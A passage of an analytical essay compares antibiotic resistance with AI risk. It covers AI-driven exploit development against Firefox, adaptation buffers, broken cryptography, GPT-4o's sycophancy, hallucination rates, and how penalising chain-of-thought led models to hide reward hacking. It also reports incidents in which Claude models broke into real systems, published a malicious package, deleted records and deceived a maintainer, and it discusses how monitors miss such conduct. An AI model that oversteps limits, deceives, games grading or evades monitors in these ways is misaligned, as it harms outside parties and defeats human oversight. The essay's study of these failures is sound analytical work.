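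The American proposal is much larger. Under the PASTEUR Act, the government would pay $75 million to $300 million a year for each drug it selected, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. The top payment alone would meet the revenue target. Members of Congress introduced the bill in 2020 and reintroduced it in February 2026, adding a scoring system because some lawmakers doubted the money would produce good drugs. The bill has never received a floor vote. The European Union adopted a pharmaceutical reform in November 2026 that includes a subscription model, but joining is voluntary, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*.

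Resistance is still getting worse in England, which had more than 400 resistant infections a week in 2025, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026). Subscriptions for two drugs could hardly have prevented that. Attempts to reduce demand have also struggled. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) reports that the British government met only one of the five domestic targets in its 2019–24 plan, the one for antibiotic use in farm animals. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture in 1945, so ignorance does not explain the delay.

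### How an adversary that reasons would differ

Resistance evolves because whatever gets past a defence survives and spreads. This does not require intelligence, but it can also happen with intelligent opponents. Attackers keep using the methods that still work against software defences, and AI training can favour faults that its tests miss. In these cases too, a remedy may work only for a time, and someone has to pay for its replacement before it fails.

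Bacteria are easier to defeat in one important respect, because their mutations are random. Suppose one cell in 100 million resists drug A, one in 100 million resists drug B, and the two mutations are independent. Then only one cell in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) resists both, and an infection of 10 billion bacteria has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a cell. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

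The same multiplication can be badly misleading when the adversary can reason. A person facing two safeguards can study them separately, practise on a copy, and combine the solutions. Two safeguards that each stop 99% of ordinary attempts may therefore let through more than one determined attacker in 10,000.

A capable adversary could also conceal its abilities. Laboratories detect resistant bacteria by growing them with the drug, and the bacteria cannot deliberately hide their resistance, but an AI system that recognised a test might behave differently during it. Resistance often slows bacterial growth, so resistant strains can become rarer when doctors stop using a drug, whereas an attacker need not forget a successful method.

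Other differences favour the defenders against AI risk. Governments can deter people by threatening to punish them, and developers can retrain or withdraw an AI system if they still control every copy. Doctors cannot do either with bacteria. But resistance has spread gradually enough for researchers to learn from one drug's failure while other drugs still worked, whereas an adversary that could plan might hide its abilities until defenders had no time to respond.

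## AI-found software flaws and the race to repair them

Software attackers, unlike bacteria, can reason about the defences they face, but a flaw is gone once developers repair it and users install the repair. Whether this helps defenders depends largely on speed, the third condition for Simon's loop. In 2026 AI models sped up both attack and repair, and researchers measured some of the times involved.

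### How people find, exploit and repair a flaw

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner does not want, such as reveal a password. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a working method of using it. An attacker has to do both, while a defender has to find the flaw and then repair it.

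Whoever finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the program's developers, who confirm it, write and test a correction (a patch), and send it out in an update. Users then install the update, which can be the slowest step. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used.

A patch can also help attackers, because it shows where the mistake was. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, as it explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read the fix, sometimes before the update goes out. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) uses the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix's publication and its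 arrival on users' computers.

Both sides can earn money from flaws. Many software companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, often to governments for spying. Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment. A flaw in a popular program therefore has a price, and a company can attract more honest searchers by raising its bounty. This is closer to Simon's loop than anything in the history of CFCs. But a company bases its bounty on its own potential losses from a flaw. The losses of a hospital that cannot open its records are largely an externality, and volunteers who maintain free software may have no money for bounties.

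Defenders also rely on attacks being expensive, and this defence weakens if AI makes exploits cheap. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that browser makers had long thought it unrealistic to eliminate exploits, and instead tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. On 7 April the company announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an independent evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant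 improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave defenders access through a programme described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Defenders could use the credits to help write patches as well as find flaws, but people still had to check and ship the patches.

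*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Epoch AI found that recorded high-severity and critical flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

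The surge may be due as much to spending as to the new model. Epoch AI points out that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, but nobody had spent so much on using them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already tried several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Mozilla credits both more capable models and its own better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

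Mythos Preview's advantage in building exploits is clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. The sceptics who had considered the two models equal were relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or on tests too easy to separate them.

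On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Defenders had already had nine weeks of restricted access to a comparable model. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. These safeguards were meant to keep the most dangerous abilities from attackers for longer.

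### From a fix to an attack

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues then used it to measure how long an attacker needs to exploit a flaw once the fix is public.

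Researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could read a file on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. The team allowed up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took 12. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project, including preparation, cost more than $100,000. A similar sum spent on attacking Google's Chrome failed to compromise it.

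Building an exploit from a patch used to require scarce expertise. In earlier experiments, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for 8. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Keeping source code secret therefore gives less protection than it once did.

Firefox and Chrome have responded by shipping updates every week. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment and goes out in the next update. If updates come every T days and an attacker needs a days to build an exploit, the average time during which the attacker has an exploit but users have no update is:

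E = (T − a)² / 2T

With weekly updates, E is 1.8 days for an attacker who needs 48 hours, and 3 days for one who needs 12 hours. With updates every four weeks, E would be 12 days for the slower attacker and 13.5 days for the faster one. Daily updates would leave the slower attacker no time. Real gaps are often longer, because developers may test a fix for weeks before shipping it and users do not install it immediately.

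Faster updates also leave developers less time for testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted another weekly rise in computer failures in November. The organisations affected mostly denied any attack and blamed causes such as hurried patching or AI overloading their systems. Mowshowitz seemed to doubt some of these denials.

When Anthropic published its technical account, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had discovered, according to Mostly Serious, a digital agency. This early count shows how large the backlog was at the start, but it is weak evidence of how quickly developers cleared it.

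### Adaptation buffers

Restricting a model gives defenders time only until others can build its equal. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that ability is widely available. Toner argues that governments cannot keep an ability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly after someone first achieves it. Controls on uranium would fail in the same way if the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. She concludes that society should use the buffer to strengthen its defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a related argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), that controlling which systems people develop becomes less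 feasible as the number of developers grows.

Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of an ability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier. Forecasting did not help much with exploits in 2026. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, someone extrapolating the trend would have expected a model like it in November 2026. With an open-weight lag of six to seven months, they would have expected a downloadable equivalent in May or June 2027. Downloadable equivalents arrived between August and November 2026.

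Estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to 16 October, found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so the comparison points to models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Yet Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. A model can evidently catch up on one important skill before it catches up on average, and attackers need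 only the skills that a particular attack requires.

The following timeline counts from the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing participants get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back its weights for two weeks | 18 |
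| About 28 August | GLM-5.3's weights are due | 20 |
| 17 September–26 October | Mozilla ships the six Firefox versions that GLM-5.3 compromises | 23–29 |
| November | The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, become public | 30–34 |

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its two-week delay to test and strengthen safety controls and to give selected security partners early access, a much shorter version of Glasswing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Mythos 5 is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, so the buffer for this kind of attack had probably ended by November, even if GLM-5.3 had not already ended it in August.

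The twenty-week buffer was ample for a well-staffed browser team with early access to the best model, but far too short for a team that went on working as before. At Mozilla's earlier pace of 30 fixes a month, developers with a backlog of 420 flaws in one program would have repaired about 140 by the time GLM-5.3's weights were due, and would not have finished until June 2027. At Mozilla's pace in April 2026, they would have finished in a month. Even after developers finish a patch, it does not protect a school or hospital until it is installed there.

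Mozilla is optimistic that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". This could happen if a program contains a limited number of flaws and developers can find them faster than they write new ones. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) asked how long a project would have to do nothing but security work before models stopped outpacing it. The single flaw found in curl suggests that a thoroughly checked program can come close to that point. Firefox had not reached it by October. Although Mozilla had repaired hundreds of flaws in April, all the attacks on Firefox's most recent versions combined a flaw from a published fix with one that Mozilla did not know about. Ament and colleagues reported the unknown flaw, and Mozilla patched it on 27 October.

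No known catastrophe has occurred so far. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but victims may not know which model an attacker used, and criminals may need more than a month to build a new tool into their operations. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) interprets their warning as an admission that the agencies could no longer restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

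Toner limits the argument for buffers to misuse. Societies have long experience with new tools that help criminals but none with machines more capable than people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover. A buffer depends on people being able to use a dangerous ability defensively before an adversary has it. If a model were misaligned, the first system with the ability would itself be the adversary.

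### Replacing broken cryptography

Some flaws lie in the mathematics a program relies on, so developers have to replace the method itself. Cryptography therefore tests whether substitution, which worked for tin and CFCs, can also work against AI. Digital signatures, for instance, let a computer check that an update comes from the software's maker. They are secure only if forging one would take an impossible amount of calculation.

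HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, which may one day break many of the methods now in use. It had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model worked for 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run.

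Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸. Halving the strength to 64 bits cuts this to about 2⁶⁴ steps, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁹, which a well-funded attacker might manage.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026). They could act that quickly because nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no devices to update, and other candidates remained. Public review is meant to find weaknesses at this stage. A method already built into browsers, bank systems and phones could not be replaced that quickly.

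That harder case may have begun in December. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies informed the US government first and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them and the US government in urging a rapid transition.

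A substitute was available because governments and researchers had prepared one for a different danger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited proposals for quantum-resistant methods in 2016, let cryptographers around the world attack them, and published its first finished standards in 2024. At the time, no quantum computer could break the cryptography in common use. The agency organised the work in response to a forecast, without waiting for the price of insecure messages to rise. If it had started in December 2026 and taken as long, it would have finished in 2034.

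Even with finished standards, replacing an encryption method takes longer than withdrawing a candidate. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and some old equipment may never receive an update. Switching also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded, because they can be kept until a way to read them appears. Whether the newly found weaknesses would allow reading those messages is not public.

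These two cases support the cornucopian claim that people find substitutes. But delay is more dangerous here than it was with metals, because a bank that replaces a broken cipher a year late may already have lost its customers' secrets.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades. After a method is invented, companies must build products from it, and people and organisations must change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much productivity from electricity, because owners had to redesign them around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect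 adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main defence against catastrophe.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, objects that this looks only at cautious adopters. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that individuals can adopt a chatbot without waiting for their employers. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospitals were still struggling with purpose-built prediction tools. It also predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, so quickly that earlier rates of adoption would be no guide.

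The 2026 evidence favours the reply that attackers can put new AI models to use quickly. Researchers used GLM-5.3 against current versions of Firefox within two months of the model's release. Attackers don't have to reassure customers or satisfy regulators, and one competent group is enough to carry out an attack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers need not go through slow organisational adoption, and they base their argument about misuse on resilience instead.

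Slow adoption can even make the danger worse, because defence also depends on adoption. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI will often be slow to replace old software too. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk, and call Glasswing important but insufficient.

Their argument for resilience has held up better. Mozilla repaired flaws fourteen times as fast as before, browsers moved to weekly updates, and Chrome withstood an attack that cost about as much as the one on Firefox. None of this required a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a ban would gain more than a few months, and fear that enforcing one would require ever wider controls over research. But the restriction on Mythos Preview gave its participants a few months, which were useful to Mozilla. Toner's position, a short delay and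 urgent repair, fits the record better than a permanent ban or immediate release.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also reassured by the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding flaws, and although anyone can use them for free, defenders came to benefit most. The comparison is weaker for Mythos Preview, because its clearest advance was in building exploits. A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but someone still has to turn the crash into an attack. The shortage of people who could do that used to protect everyone who was slow to update.

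Resilience has not come about by itself either. Anthropic subsidised much of the search for flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have invested too little. They attribute this to a policymaking process that requires many agencies to cooperate and lets any of several block action. The 2026 record shows that a single unexpected advance can shorten the warning time by months, even when AI progress is otherwise close to its trend. It is not enough to settle the reply's larger claim that self-improving AI will make past experience irrelevant.

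## AI faults that customers notice and faults that stay hidden

An AI model may flatter its users, invent facts or cheat at a task. Developers correct these faults mainly by further training, which makes some behaviours more common and others less common, so a correction depends on what the developer can observe. Customers who notice a fault can complain or buy from a rival, which gives the developer a financial reason to act. For misalignment, this is the closest equivalent to Simon's loop, and it has worked at least once on a large scale.

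### The flattering GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

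The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The misalignment was mild, and OpenAI removed it within days.

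Customer approval helped cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. The update also included several other changes that each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

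OpenAI also relied on customer approval in its final check of the update. It gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and approved the update, a decision it later called wrong.

A thumbs-up records that one answer pleased one person at that moment, but the harm of flattery builds up over many conversations. It took a public outcry for OpenAI to take that harm into account. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and reports that several journalists were already preparing stories. The outcry came because the flattery was crude. Milder flattery might have gone on pleasing people indefinitely, since a user whose bad plan is praised has no obvious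 reason to complain.

Everything else about the case made the fault easier to correct. OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, still had the old version, and lost little by going back to it. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat behavioural faults as a reason to delay a launch. Bailey's argument for learning by trial and error fits this kind of episode well.

### Guessing rates that buyers can compare

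Invented facts are harder for a customer to notice than flattery, because someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer. Outside testers can help here. The firm Artificial Analysis gives models a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance:

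hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + admissions of ignorance)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put the September 2026 rate at 15% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, against Argon's 50%. Out of 200 questions, Argon would get 100 right and 15 wrong and decline 85, while Astra would get 126 right and 38 wrong and decline 36. The two models are almost level when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, and their overall scores on the test were also close, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss that Astra gives more than twice as many wrong answers, which matters a great deal to a hospital but less to a researcher who checks every answer.

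Companies have some reason to lower their rates. Artificial Analysis attributes part of Argon's high place in its general ranking to fewer hallucinations. Product coverage now reports the rates too. The headline of Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls that model the least likely to hallucinate. It was a little unfair to Google's other model. In late October Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon's rate at 11%, Argon's at 4% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%. (Argon's rate had been 15% a month earlier, so figures from different months may not be comparable.)

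It is less clear that buyers act on these numbers. The same firm's report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), gave a rate of 59%. Two of the three leading developers were still selling top models that guessed on at least half of the questions they could not answer. Perhaps their customers value the extra correct answers more, or check the models' work. The fault should shrink fastest where a wrong answer costs the buyer money. It can shrink only because someone who knows the right answers can mark the test.

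### A penalty on written reasoning

Cheating is harder to measure. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that a program has to pass. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and they often mention a shortcut there before taking it. *CoT Monitoring*, research that OpenAI published in March 2025, found that using a second model to read this reasoning can catch far more cheating than monitoring only the first model's actions and final answers, even when the second model is the weaker of the two.

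A developer who can read about a model's shortcuts will be tempted to penalise them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention cheating less.

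These percentages describe different things, and combining them shows how misleading the first one was. If the 26% rise measures cheating accurately, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end of training for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention fell only 10%, from 888 to about 801. Anyone who counted cheating words would have reported a 61% improvement while cheating was increasing.

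Training a model against a signal of a fault can destroy the signal and leave the fault. Suppose a model passes a task 60% of the time when it works honestly and 90% of the time when it takes a shortcut. It gets one point for a pass and loses half a point for mentioning a shortcut. Honest work then scores 0.6 on average, a shortcut that the model mentions scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a shortcut that it doesn't mention scores 0.9. The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, but training favours the highest-scoring behaviour, which is silent cheating. For honest work to score highest, the developer would also have to catch more than 60% of the silent shortcuts and deduct the same half point for each.

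The model need not intend to deceive anyone. Some of its attempts happen to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning, those attempts score higher, and training reinforces them, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria to multiply. Copper does not respond this way to being measured. However often a mining company assays its ore, and whatever it pays for a good result, the ore contains the same amount of copper. (A dishonest assayer might respond to the payment, which is the closer comparison.)

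Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* concludes that developers should train a model on its final output and never on the signal they use to detect misbehavior. This rule is hard to follow because light penalties work. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding the monitor to the reward produced more capable and better aligned models when optimization pressure was low, but that models learned to hide their intentions when it was higher. A company that briefly trained on its monitor's signal would see good results and might well decide to do more of it.

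Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave this run as an example of why. One small run cannot establish how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the effect was in the same direction as in OpenAI's earlier experiments. The damage was also limited, since Google could still detect silent shortcuts by examining the solutions. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

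A customer reading the reasoning of both versions of such a model could have noticed only that the one that hid more of its cheating looked cleaner.

### Models that entered real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is standard in such tests.

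Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, which required an email address. It tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could register one. When that failed, it opened an account with a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

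The other models behaved badly in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded it was a replica. It stopped attacking when it realised its mistake, but usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

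Anthropic first described the three incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic therefore identified two faults: reasoning biased towards continuing, and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

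The assessment found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. These findings are evidence against reading the incidents as the start of an AI rebellion, but they do not make the models' own accounts reliable. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

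A fifth incident, which Anthropic assessed separately, did involve deception. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a test in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Deceiving an outsider to complete a task is different from hiding actions from the developer, but it uses some of the same skills.

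The institute's researchers then rebuilt the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so the fault is not unique to Anthropic's.

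Customers did not find any of these incidents. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of tests. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and came to light about seven months later, in August. By comparison, OpenAI took three days to recognise the problem of GPT-4o's flattery. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. The break-ins were an externality for the organisations affected, which had bought nothing in the transaction and so had no subscription to cancel.

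Anthropic nevertheless made changes, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is one of a series of posts on tighter monitoring and stricter rules for outside testing partners. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This was a substantial improvement within months, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

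The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, but Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A newer monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Commercial pressure does not correct a fault that the developer's own tests and monitors classify as harmless.

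### Whether there is a second try

All these faults were survivable, and developers learned from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will stop being true. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe themselves as more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, which weakens the comparison with Ehrlich. They make an exception for AI more intelligent than people because other technologies don't "plot ways to escape, or build even more powerful technology".

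Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can work for AI only while the systems are too weak to overpower humanity. They expect that a system will eventually be strong enough to do so, and that the safety methods developed by then must work on it at the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to correct it. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't fetch back for repair. They also hold that current methods give people very little control over what an AI pursues, so the first attempt would probably fail.

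Good results from less capable systems would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that its rate of bad behaviour is below about 3/n, or one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations that matter. A test in which the model has no chance of escaping human control may not resemble a situation in which it has one, and running 3,000 more such tests would not fix that.

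Neil Chilson disputes much of this in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book for Reason. He argues that complex systems often correct themselves, and that people have always relied on things they did not fully understand, including markets. Markets, societies and ecosystems would respond to what a superintelligent machine did, and these responses "will constrain the AI through feedback". He adds that some complex systems cannot be predicted by any shortcut, however intelligent the predictor, so a machine trying to control civilisation would face much the same uncertainty as human planners.

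The last point is a good objection to any scenario that needs an AI to foresee everything, but an attacker seldom needs to. PyPI's defences show both the value of Chilson's argument and its limit. PyPI had blocked some disposable email providers, and a phone number requirement stopped Mythos 5 for a while. The model then found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Feedback from the world slowed the model down, but the model also learned from it. Unpredictability also makes defence harder, because defenders have to anticipate what the AI will do.

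Chilson also says that language models only predict, and that programmers write the parts that set goals, plan and act, using methods people can inspect. The 2026 incidents are strong evidence against this. The trained models themselves chose the next step, took it and revised their plans over runs of 10 to 34 hours, without human intervention. Chilson's comparison with markets also has a difficulty, because markets generated great prosperity but kept producing CFCs until governments intervened.

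The psychologist Steven Pinker is a longtime critic of extinction forecasts. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* argued that engineers develop AI in steps, as they do other technologies, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it to make it work better and more safely. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker refused in an open letter in the magazine Quillette, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. He returned to the subject with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026), published in Quillette two months later.

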